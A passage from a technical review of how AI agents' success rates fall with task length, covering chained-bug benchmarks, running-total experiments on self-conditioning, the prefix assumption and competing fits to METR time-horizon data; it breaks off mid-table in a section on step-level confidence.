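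A correct starting state may also contain work that the agent could not have done itself. In the set-up with no summarising or helper agents, 318 of the 663 failures on second and third bugs involved a bug that the same model had solved when it started from correct code. Some of these failures must be due to chance, since an agent can solve a bug once and miss it the next time. Where Jin and colleagues could trace the failure to a single file, the agent had left out a needed change about nine times as often as it had made an unwanted one. In a chain from the project MONAI, the developers' fix for an early bug changed five files. The agent changed only the two named in the bug report, and a later bug's tests relied on the changes to the other three. A test that starts from the developers' code therefore measures how well an agent works after someone else has made such changes.

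### Scores that cannot be multiplied

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger drop. It reconstructs the development of seven software projects as 98 milestones, each a coherent piece of new functionality. Models scored above 80% when they started each milestone from the correct version of the project, but the best score was 38.03%, by Claude Opus 4.6, when they built on their own earlier work. On the machine-learning library scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 93.2% to 21.1%.

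These scores aren't probabilities of success, so raising them to a power would be meaningless. Each milestone's score combines the share of required tests that the agent fixed with the share of changed test results that improved. An agent that fixes eight of ten required tests and breaks two others scores about 0.81, even though it has failed the milestone. When Deng and colleagues counted a milestone as complete only if it passed every test, no agent completed more than 13.37% of milestones in continuous work.

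The 38% is also an average over milestones, whereas the rule concerns the chance of completing a whole sequence. If each milestone were as easy in continuous work as on its own, the average would stay above 80% for a sequence of any length. The fall to 38% is good evidence that working on their own code made later milestones harder for the agents. A test of the multiplication rule would measure how often an agent fully completes each milestone from correct code, multiply those rates along each line of dependent milestones, and compare the results with how often the agent completes whole lines in continuous work.

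Even pass-or-fail results for the parts of a task may not match what happens in a full run. *Imaging-101* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on scientific imaging tasks, first on planning and on writing the program's components, then on the whole task. The model completed 5 of the 7 tasks for which it had got both the plan and the components right, and 3 of the 22 for which it had got both wrong. If its full runs had matched the separate tests, it would have completed all 7 and none of the 22. The numbers are small, but they show that an agent can revise a bad plan when it sees the results, and can also fail to assemble good components.

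### What makes the rule too optimistic or too pessimistic

| Comparison | Predicted | Observed | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| *APIFlow-Bench*, 19 models, 20-part chains | 41.4% | 74.4% | −0.59 |
| *Beyond pass@1*, Mistral Small 3.2, long tasks | 29.5% | 62.6% | −0.75 |
| *Beyond pass@1*, Qwen3 30B, long tasks | 33.0% | 22.2% | +0.40 |
| Jin and colleagues, seven models, chains of bugs | 20.0% | 17.0% | +0.16 |

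The rule predicts too many failures when an agent can pass the whole task without getting every part right the first time. This happens when the final result doesn't depend on every part, when the grader doesn't check intermediate steps, or when the agent can fix a mistake before it is checked. The first two cases probably explain much of the negative residual in *APIFlow-Bench*.

A forecast based on separate tests of a task's parts is too optimistic when the whole task requires something those tests leave out. *h1* (2025), a paper on training models to reason over longer problems, argues that chained problems need skills that single ones never exercise, such as keeping track of intermediate values. It therefore multiplies step accuracy by a second factor for those skills, and this factor can fall as the chain grows. The forecast is also too optimistic when some requirements appear only in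 the grader, or when checkpoints tell the agent what to do next or supply preparatory work that it would have skipped.

An experiment can also be designed to remove most of these differences. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving disks between pegs according to fixed rules. Every move is necessary, and the correct position before each move is known, so the researchers could measure the error rate on a random sample of moves. The error rate stayed almost the same as they added disks. In ordinary agent work, the steps are rarely so uniform, and the correct state is rarely known so completely.

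The starting state matters most to a forecaster when the success rates come from records of the agent's past runs. Those records include steps taken after a mistake, which made the product of the rates far too low for GPT-5.5. Rates measured from correct code make the product too high if the agent's own code, even when it passes the tests, is harder to build on than the developers' code. This overestimate was small in *ChainSWE*, but its chains were only three bugs long.

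## Why the same step fails more often in a longer task

Short tasks are easy to run and check, so most measured error rates come from them. Applying such a rate to a longer task assumes that the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short task (the *prefix assumption*). Ordinary benchmark results can't test this assumption, because their short and long tasks are different tasks. A proper test has to keep the step the same and change only what surrounds it.

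### Keeping a running total

In a September 2025 experiment, Sinha and colleagues gave each model a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 five-letter words. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the new total. The dictionary supplied all the knowledge it needed and the sequence of words supplied the plan, so the model only had to carry the plan out.

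The researchers tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters (a rough measure of a model's size) and told them to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the share of runs without a mistake fell below half within 15 turns. If its step accuracy had stayed at 99%, the share would have taken 69 turns to fall that far.

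The accuracy of individual turns also fell as the runs went on. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to whatever total it had last reported, so the fall means new mistakes became more frequent. The models stayed almost perfect over long runs when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers. When they were given the numbers and only had to keep a running total, their accuracy declined slowly. They had the most trouble when they had to look up numbers and keep a total at the same time.

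### Mistakes in the model's own history

Turn accuracy could fall because the conversation gets longer or because it fills up with the model's own mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower than at turn 1, so length alone reduced it. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect they call *self-conditioning*. A plausible cause is that training teaches language models to continue a text in the way it began, so a model is likely to follow a list of wrong totals with another wrong one.

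Using a larger model reduced the effect of task length on accuracy, but not the effect of earlier errors. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy still dropped as the error rate in the history rose.

Reasoning before answering removed the effect of earlier mistakes in Qwen3 models trained to reason this way. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers, which may be why the mistakes did not lower their accuracy. Reasoning also let models do far more work in one turn. With at least 80% accuracy, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers in a single turn, Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, while DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could add no more than six without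 reasoning.

A model has more trouble ignoring an earlier mistake when that mistake is an attempt at the same problem. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem and told them to check each one before writing their own. On ten hard problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, one wrong solution lowered the accuracy of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, from 52% to 18%, and that of Qwen3-32B from 65% to 41%. The open models' accuracy still dropped when they were told outright that the solution was wrong. The strongest models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, hardly changed on these problems and lost about 6 and 4 percentage points on a similar set from 2025. Reasoning therefore doesn't reliably protect a model from the effect of earlier mistakes.

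*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) reports larger effects in GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Wrong answers presented as the model's own earlier replies lowered accuracy by an average of 37% on spatial reasoning problems, and five wrong attempts lowered it by 36% on coding problems. But the coding test used only problems that each model had already failed once, and the history repeated a wrong answer to the same question the model had to answer next. These results probably apply better to an agent retrying a failed repair than to one that has made a mistake and moved on to the next part of its task.

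Since old mistakes do harm, one remedy is to delete old text. Sinha and colleagues found that a model kept a correct running total for longer when it saw only its most recent turns, because the latest value is all it needs. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) reports that deletion hurt in a task with tool calls. The model, gpt-oss-120b, had to compute MD5, a standard digital fingerprint of a text, through 196 calls that each depended on earlier results. Of the 34 runs that produced a fingerprint with one provider's service, 21 were correct, which corresponds to a step accuracy of about 99.75%. Another 71 runs, some of them aborted during development, produced no fingerprint. Success collapsed when the software removed the model's earlier reasoning from its context.

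### The same steps at two lengths

The running-total experiments compare early turns with late ones. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, instead compared the same early steps in a short task and a long one. The model started from a given digit and repeatedly multiplied by one number and added another, taking both from lists in the prompt:

xₖ = aₖxₖ₋₁ + bₖ.

The lists kept every result between 0 and 9. Each 24-step chain was the first half of a 48-step chain, with the same starting digit and numbers. Zhao generated 100 chains and ran each one eight times at each length.

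Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched on, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) when they were the whole task, and in 573 of 800 (72%) when the task had 48 steps. These results correspond to an error rate of about 0.6% per step in the short task and 1.4% in the first 24 steps of the long one. The model did better with the short version on 65 chains, worse on 17 and equally well on 18. On two new sets of chains, its success rate on the first 24 steps was 9.5 to 14 percentage points higher in the short version, depending on the set and the sampling settings.

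With the settings the model's developers recommend, nearly all of the difference appeared just before step 24. Among runs that were correct up to step 18, 1.8% failed in the next six steps if the task ended at step 24, and 13.4% failed in those steps if it continued to step 48.

In a longer chain, the model has more numbers to read and more results to produce. Zhao separated these effects by giving the model the lists for 48 steps but asking only for the first 24 results. This required telling the model to stop after 24, so Zhao also measured the effect of that instruction. The table shows by how many percentage points each change lowered success on the shared first steps.

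| Change | Qwen3-8B, 24 to 48 steps | gpt-oss-20b, 48 to 96 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Longer lists in the prompt | 11.5 | 16.9 |
| More results requested | 1.3 | 11.4 |
| Added instruction | −3.3 | 3.3 |
| **Total** | **9.5** | **31.5** |

For Qwen3-8B, the effect of requesting more results was too small to distinguish from zero, and nearly all the harm came from the longer lists. The longer lists added only 144 tokens to the prompt, far too few to test the model's ability to handle long texts. The model also wrote about 40% more text when the lists were longer, so the harm could come from having to find the right entry in a longer list or from the longer reasoning.

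Zhao tested gpt-oss-20b on longer chains because 24 steps were too easy for it. Its success rate fell more, and both longer lists and more requested results lowered it. In 69 of the 800 runs at 96 steps, the model gave no readable answer, which Zhao counted as a failure. Even if all 69 were counted as correct, the difference would be at least 22.8 points.

Extra text can cause errors in one part of a step and have little effect on the others. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process 400 records one at a time without reasoning. At each step, the model added two numbers from the record and updated a count of the records so far. It made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. When Serval inserted irrelevant text before each record, the count went wrong in all 20 runs, but errors in processing the current record did not clearly increase.

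The effect also appears in a much newer model, Claude Opus 5. Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, selected science questions that each model had answered correctly in all three attempts, then put several unrelated ones in a single prompt. With ten questions per prompt, Claude Opus 5 lost about 7 percentage points of accuracy. In a separate test on the full set of questions, with six per prompt, it lost only 0.9 points.

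Li and colleagues attribute such losses to models reasoning less about each question. Putting ten questions in one prompt would cut the reasoning on each to about 29% of its usual length, in the median case across their models and datasets. Questions that normally needed long reasoning were affected most. This can't be the whole explanation for Zhao's chains, because Qwen3-8B wrote more text per step in the longer chains (195 tokens) than in the shorter ones (144).

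Zhao's experiments cover two open models and one kind of arithmetic, without any tools. The models received all the numbers at the start, whereas an agent repairing a program discovers much of its input as it works. Longer agent tasks may begin with longer specifications or larger codebases, which could make their first steps harder for a similar reason. The arithmetic results don't show how large that effect would be.

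### Falling accuracy in recorded runs

Recorded agent runs also show accuracy falling, but the cause is harder to identify. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) analysed 10,664 runs by nine models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3. Much stronger models have since replaced all of them. The tasks included keeping account balances, editing a short string and following a hidden chain of links with a search tool. In the longer runs, average step accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last third. Mittal concludes that the hazard rises during a run.

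A step can fail because of an earlier error, and the models rarely recovered from one. If a model reports the wrong account balance at step 5 and then handles every later transaction correctly, its later balances are still wrong. *Dude, Where's My State?* (2026) separates new errors from those carried over from earlier steps in a 64-step running sum. Of the 45 wrong steps, 19 occurred because the model failed to supply a value it needed, and the other 26 were wrong because of an earlier error.

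A mixture of easy and hard tasks can then produce Mittal's figures exactly, without any step becoming harder. Suppose a model never errs on 44% of its tasks. On the rest, it has a 28% chance of making its first error at each step, and it never repairs one. In runs of 30 steps, average step accuracy would be 0.58 over the first ten steps and 0.44 over the last ten, because by then nearly all the hard tasks have gone wrong. The hazard on each task is constant throughout. (The real mixture must be different, since Mittal found that the first error usually came about a third of the way through.)

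Mittal's projections may be averages over some models and tasks with almost no errors and others with many. They give 42% success over 8 steps and 24% over 100. No single step accuracy fits both, since one that gave 42% over 8 steps would give almost zero over 100. Mittal says the projections come from the mean step accuracy of 0.61, but that would give only 2% over 8 steps.

Late steps can also be harder in themselves. Serval's model had to flag records it had seen before, and its hazard on this part of the task rose from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1% afterwards. But repeats from 150 or 300 records back could only occur late in a run. For repeats from 5 or 40 records back, the model missed 7 of 120 before step 200 and 4 of 100 afterwards, so recognising a recent record did not get harder. But false alarms on new records rose from 1 in 3,860 to 39 in 3,740, perhaps because the model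 had more old records to confuse them with.

Evidence from newer models has the same problem. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on writing code for simulated 3D scenes. GPT-6 Astra's scores on 13-stage scenes were about a fifth of its scores on short tasks, but each stage of the longer scenes may also be harder.

Mittal's paper includes one controlled comparison, in which models performed the same operations with either their full history or a shortened one. Each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 36% with the full history and 50% with the shortened one. This fits Pai and Xian's finding that deleting old text can remove information the model still needs.

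### What the short task would have predicted

Zhao's first experiment shows how far off a forecast from a short task can be. Qwen3-8B completed the 24-step task in 87% of runs, so the multiplication rule predicts that it would complete a 48-step task in about 76%. The second half was no harder on its own. When Zhao gave the model steps 25 to 48 as a separate task in a later experiment, starting from the correct intermediate value, its error rate was about the same as on a normal 24-step task.

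Yet the model got all 48 steps right in at most 22% of runs. This limit follows from Zhao's report that the completion rate was 49.5 points below the rate predicted from the first half of the same runs. That prediction cannot exceed 72%, the share of runs still correct at step 24. In the previous section's terms, the horizon residual is at least 1.2.

The failure of the prefix assumption explains only part of the gap. A prediction based on measured accuracy in the first half of the long task would still have put the completion rate at 51% or higher. Most of the shortfall arose after step 24, as at most about 31% of the runs still correct at that point finished.

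A step's error rate therefore depends on its position and on the length of the task, so a rate measured on short tasks may not hold in long ones. Zhao recommends that benchmarks include versions of a task that share their first steps, and record whether each run is still correct at checkpoints fixed in advance. This would show how far a short-task error rate can be trusted, but only for tasks whose intermediate results someone can check.

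## What time-horizon measurements reveal about failure rates

In ordinary software work, it is rarely possible to check every step an agent takes and count its errors. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, records only whether an agent completes each task, then compares the results across tasks of very different lengths. Several researchers have used its public data, which cover tens of thousands of runs, to study whether an agent's hazard stays constant, falls or rises during a task.

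### How METR measures a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. The shortest are single actions that take a person a few seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four files. Repairing the input files of a molecular simulation takes about 9 minutes, and working out from examples how to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. The longest are day-long projects, such as making a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster.

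To find these times, METR paid professionals with about five years' experience to attempt the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. For 21 tasks, the researchers estimated the time themselves. Each agent attempted each task about eight times, and every run counted as a success or a failure.

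For each agent, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve of success against the logarithm of human time:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. An agent with a horizon of 2 hours and a β of 0.86 would succeed on 80% of 24-minute tasks, 50% of 2-hour tasks and 12% of 20-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is 24 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that the models they tested had 80% horizons 4 to 6 times shorter than their 50% horizons.

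That gap comes from the fitted curve, which has only two parameters. The 80% horizon is therefore not an independent measurement, as METR (2026) noted in January. If an agent improves on very long tasks, the curve can flatten, and the 80% horizon can fall even though the agent does no worse on short tasks.

A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the agent works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. METR also excludes long tasks that are easy to split into independent pieces, and would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The chains of unrelated subtasks in some of the experiments described earlier would not count as long tasks by this standard.

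### The current figures

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, 31 of which take people at least 8 hours, up from 14. METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. Some models' horizons changed considerably on the new suite. GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and a 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon in the release, at 320 minutes (95% interval 170 to 729 minutes).

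In March, METR corrected an error in the curve fitting, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026). That month, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model completed most of the suite, leaving few tasks hard enough to show where its success rate dropped. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks.

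A further METR update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Citing The Information, Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

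The human times are another source of error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data without treating those times as exact, which widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%. Accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of a task's length, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Growth from one model to the next is therefore better established than any one model's horizon, but a forecast for a particular agent requires that agent's horizon.

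### A half-life for each agent

Soon after METR published its first results, Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of work, with minutes measured by how long a person would need. Its success rate then falls exponentially:

P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

The 50% horizon h is then a half-life, so the agent's chance of success halves each time the task gets longer by h. This is the multiplication rule, with task length measured in human minutes instead of steps. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

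The half-life model has only one parameter, so a single measured horizon determines the agent's success rate at every length. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon (ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) ≈ 0.32), the 90% horizon is about a seventh, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. Ord thought the exponential fitted METR's data about as well as the logistic curve did, but compared them by eye and called for a formal test. Ord argued that if the model is right, long tasks probably consist of many subtasks that all have to succeed, and agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

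For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data Ord used, the 50% horizon was 59 minutes and the 80% horizon was 15 minutes, a factor of about 4. The half-life model predicts a factor of 3.1, and Ord considered the difference within the margin of error. But Kwa and colleagues report factors of 4 to 6, and if noise were the only cause of the difference, some models should have had factors below 3.1.

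Human results fit the model less well. People completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours, so a constant hazard would give them a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting failed subtasks, but also that the human curve might combine results from people of different ability.

### A hazard that seems to fall

Hamilton (2026) tested the constant hazard by fitting a curve that allows the hazard to change. The Weibull distribution, a standard tool in studies of survival and of machine failure, gives

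P(success) = exp(−(t/λ)^κ)

where λ sets the time scale and κ the shape. If κ is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is Ord's. If κ is above 1, the hazard rises as the task goes on, as it does for a part that wears out. If κ is below 1, the hazard falls. With κ = 0.7, for example, it drops by about 19% each time the elapsed human time doubles.

Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model. The strongest models had values between 0.6 and 0.9, and people had about 0.37. The models' κ values are largely another way of describing the gap between their 50% and 80% horizons. If a Weibull curve's 80% horizon is 4 times shorter than its 50% horizon, κ is 0.82, and if it is 6 times shorter, κ is 0.63.

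This persuaded Ord to give up the half-life model. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord held that agents' hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on", so that they do better than a half-life predicts on tasks longer than their horizon and worse on shorter ones.

The choice of curve has little effect on predictions for tasks near the horizon but a large effect for tasks much shorter or longer. The table compares three curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of 2 hours. The Weibull and logistic curves also share an 80% horizon of 24 minutes.

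| Task length | Half-life | Weibull (κ = 0.70) | Logistic (β = 0.86) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 93% | 87% | 88% |
| 24 minutes | 87% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 25% | 32% | 35% |
| 20 hours | 0.1% | 3% | 12% |
| **99% horizon** | 104 seconds | 18 seconds | 35 seconds |

METR's data do not show which curve is right. In Hamilton's comparison, the Weibull fitted better for seven language models and the logistic for seven others. Ord estimates that the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long on the fitted Weibull as on the fitted logistic, a much larger difference than in this example. METR does not report 99% horizons. Measuring them would require many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. The length of task that an agent can almost always complete is therefore uncertain by a factor of ten or more.

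### How a mixture of tasks imitates a falling hazard

Hamilton's κ describes how success varies across tasks. Hamilton and Ord interpret it as describing what happens during a task, which requires a further inference. A κ below 1 can arise simply because some tasks are harder than others of the same length, as an earlier section showed for pooled step accuracies.

Suppose half of all tasks are hard and the agent works on them with a half-life of 30 minutes. The other half are easy, with a half-life of 8 hours. The hazard on every task is constant. The success rate over the whole collection is the average of the two exponentials:

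| Task length | Hard tasks | Easy tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 50% | 96% | 73% |
| 1 hour | 25% | 92% | 58% |
| 2 hours | 6% | 84% | 45% |
| 4 hours | 0.4% | 71% | 36% |
| 8 hours | 0.002% | 50% | 25% |

The pooled 50% horizon is 91 minutes and the 80% horizon is 20 minutes, a ratio of 4.5, within the range that Kwa and colleagues measured. If the last column were the survival curve of a single kind of task, it would imply a hazard that falls from 1.2% per minute at the start to 0.14% per minute after several hours. The pooled hazard falls because almost all the successes on long tasks come from the easy half.

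The same column is also compatible with a hazard that rises during every task. Each kind of task could have a breaking point, a length before which the hazard is zero and at which failure is certain. If 73% of tasks have breaking points beyond 30 minutes, 58% beyond an hour, 45% beyond two hours and so on, the pooled success rates are exactly those in the table.

Zhao proves that any logistic horizon curve with β of 1 or less, and any Weibull curve with κ of 1 or less, could come from a mixture of tasks with constant hazards. For the logistic curve, β is 1 or less exactly when the 50% horizon is at least 4 times the 80% horizon, and the measured ratios of 4 to 6 all meet this condition. Under a standard model in which tasks differ by a fixed multiplier on their hazard, the fitted κ is only a lower limit on the κ within each task, so a fitted value of 0.6 is consistent with a falling, constant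 or rising hazard. When Zhao simulated runs with a constant hazard on tasks of varying difficulty, a Weibull fit gave κ = 0.53.

Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper, noting that every task could have a constant hazard even if the combined results didn't show it. Testing more tasks or fitting a better curve would not show which hypothesis is right, because both predict the same success rates at every task length.

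METR's results show that a model can be much more reliable on some tasks than on others of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had a 50% chance of success, six runs of a task would all have the same result only about 3% of the time.

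### What repeated runs add

The three explanations predict different results when an agent attempts the same task twice. In the two-group example, a single run of a one-hour task succeeds 58% of the time. If all one-hour tasks were equally hard, two runs would both succeed on 34% of them (0.58²). With breaking points, the second run always has the same result as the first, so both succeed on 58%. With the two constant half-lives, both succeed on 45%.

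The 45% chance that two one-hour runs both succeed is also the success rate of a single run on a two-hour task. The two rates are exactly equal for any mixture of constant hazards, because two one-hour runs carry the same total hazard as one two-hour run. If two runs both succeed more often than one run of twice the length, the hazard must grow with length, and if they do so less often, it must shrink.

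Zhao turns this comparison into a measurement. Plot the chance that two runs both succeed against task length, next to the ordinary single-run curve. The curve for pairs lies to the left, and Zhao measures the distance between them in doublings of task length. A distance of one doubling means a constant hazard, less than one means a rising hazard, and more than one a falling hazard. (In the Weibull model the distance is 1/k, where k is the shape within tasks.)

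With GPT-5 always solving a third of tasks, never solving another third and succeeding in about half its runs on the rest, two runs of the same task would both succeed roughly 40% of the time. The logistic curves Zhao fitted to GPT-5 give a lower success rate for a single run at twice its horizon, between 32% and 37% depending on the version of METR's suite. This difference suggests a rising hazard. Zhao estimates the distance for GPT-5 at 0.46 doublings (95% interval 0.27 to 0.76) from the full Time Horizon 1.1 data.

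Zhao applied the method to both of METR's public data sets, one with 41,629 runs on the original 170 tasks and one with 24,008 runs on the 228 tasks of Time Horizon 1.1. The two share 155 tasks, so the second is not an independent check on the first. The first set had enough repeated runs for 33 models, and the second for 20. The table shows how many models with horizons of at least 100 minutes had an interval entirely below one doubling, which is the evidence for a rising hazard.

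| Runs or tasks included | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 models | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs started at different times | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks of up to 4 hours | 3 of 5 | 8 of 9 |
| Only tasks with measured human times | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Only tasks with estimated human times | too few data | 0 of 6 |

No model's interval lay entirely above one doubling in any of the main analyses, so the repeated runs do not support a hazard that falls during a task. Zhao does not claim to have ruled out such a hazard. Zhao reports that *The declining hazard reported for AI agents is a pooling artefact*, a paper under anonymous review, reached a similar conclusion and found shapes above 1 after correcting for differences between tasks.

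The finding that the hazard rises for the strongest models is less secure. It disappears for all ten models in Time Horizon 1.1 when the analysis includes only tasks on which METR had timed people. Zhao suggests that errors in the human times or a different mix of tasks could be responsible, but could not identify the cause. The intervals are also not corrected for the large number of comparisons.

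The method also depends on several conditions, none of which the data can confirm. Repeated runs of a task must be independent. If a server fault spoils several runs that METR launched together, the hazard appears to rise more steeply than it does. Comparing only runs started at least an hour apart reduces this risk, but leaves only five of the ten strongest models in the newer data. The spread of difficulty must be the same among long tasks as among short ones, and METR must not have repeated or excluded runs in a way that depended on their results. The single-run curve must also be logistic.

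### Why end results cannot check the prefix assumption

Even if all those conditions hold, the measured shape describes how success falls from shorter tasks to longer ones. It describes the course of a single run only if the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task (the prefix assumption). METR's data contain each task at only one length and record only how each run ended.

Suppose an agent completes a one-hour task in 90% of runs and a two-hour extension of it in 60%. Under the prefix assumption, 90% of the longer runs are still correct after an hour, and two thirds of those stay correct through the second hour. The chance of failing therefore rises from 10% in the first hour to 33% in the second. But the longer task might instead be harder from the beginning, perhaps because it has a longer specification. If the agent had a 77% chance of getting through each hour, the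 hazard would be constant and the completion rate would still be about 60% (0.77²).

More runs of either version would only measure the 90% and the 60% more precisely. Zhao proves that no statistic computed from end results can rule out the prefix assumption as long as success falls with length on each task, because a model that obeys the assumption can reproduce the data perfectly, whatever happens in the early steps of long tasks. End results can contradict the assumption only in special cases, such as when agents complete the longer version more often than the shorter one.

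In this example, recording whether each run of the two-hour task is still correct at one hour would show which case applies, because 90% of runs would be correct at that point in the first case and 77% in the second. Forecasts made at one hour would also differ, since a run that is still correct has a 67% chance of finishing in the first case and a 77% chance in the second.

The prefix assumption failed in Zhao's arithmetic chains, described in the previous section. Those experiments recorded every step, so Zhao could compare the shape estimated from end results with the shape within runs. In all five comparisons, the estimate from end results showed the steeper rise. If METR's long tasks are likewise harder from their first steps, the rise that Zhao found for the strongest models is at least partly an artefact. Nobody has yet run METR's tasks at two lengths to check this.

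### Forecasting a class of tasks and forecasting one run

A horizon is best used to forecast the average result on many tasks that resemble METR's and have lengths near the horizon, where the different curves nearly agree. Even there, success does not necessarily fall smoothly with length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used data from 26 models to estimate, rather than assume, how difficulty rises with human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. A constant hazard would mean many more failures on half-hour tasks than on two-minute ones, so a half-life fitted to the whole suite will be wrong in this range.

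The forecaster also has to measure human time as METR does. When Kwa and colleagues had agents and people fix problems in METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained it, and the agents succeeded as often as the contractors' times would predict. A fix that takes a maintainer 20 minutes could count as 100 minutes to 6 hours on METR's scale. A team that enters its own working times into a horizon curve will expect far too many successes.

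The forecast transfers poorly to other kinds of work. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. Its November update included tasks that depend on judgment, and in one of them, according to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. Some of that difference may come from the extrapolation, since Naam estimated the METR horizons from scores on another index.

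A horizon is a much weaker guide to the outcome of a single task. GPT-5's horizon implies a 50% chance of success on every task of about two and a quarter hours, although the model nearly always succeeds on a third of such tasks and nearly always fails on another third. Forecasting 50% for all of them gives a Brier score of 0.25. A forecaster who knew each task's success rate would score about 0.08, even if the model had a 50% chance on every task in the remaining third. The 80% horizon has the same problem. It is the length at which success averages 80% over many tasks, so an agent may always complete four fifths of those tasks and never complete the rest.

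The result of one earlier attempt at a task predicts success better than the task's length does. For GPT-5 on tasks near its time horizon, the chance of success rises from 50% to about 80% after one success and falls to about 20% after one failure. The chance that repeated runs all succeed also falls less than a half-life model predicts. An analysis by Merlet Echavarría, which Zhao cites, found that the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time is about 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon, whereas a constant hazard would make it 4 times shorter.

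GPT-5 sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails on a third of the tasks, and earlier attempts are least useful for predicting the outcome on those tasks. Two attempts at the same task share the task's length, the model's time horizon and the record of earlier attempts, so a forecast based on those numbers is the same for both, even when one succeeds and the other fails.

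## How step-level estimates are obtained and combined

To distinguish between two attempts at the same task, a forecaster needs information from the attempts themselves. This includes the confidence the agent states, the probabilities it assigned to its own words, and the activity inside its network. Each source gives one number per step, and the forecaster must turn those numbers into a single forecast.

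*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) includes a short run for which this choice matters a great deal. The agent had to identify someone who was headmaster of a school between the 1940s and the 1960s, taught a future Nobel laureate, and became an ambassador in the 1970s. The question comes from BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts on the web. At each step, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

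| Step | Action | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for a headmaster who became an ambassador | 70% |
| 2 | Reword the same search | 65% |
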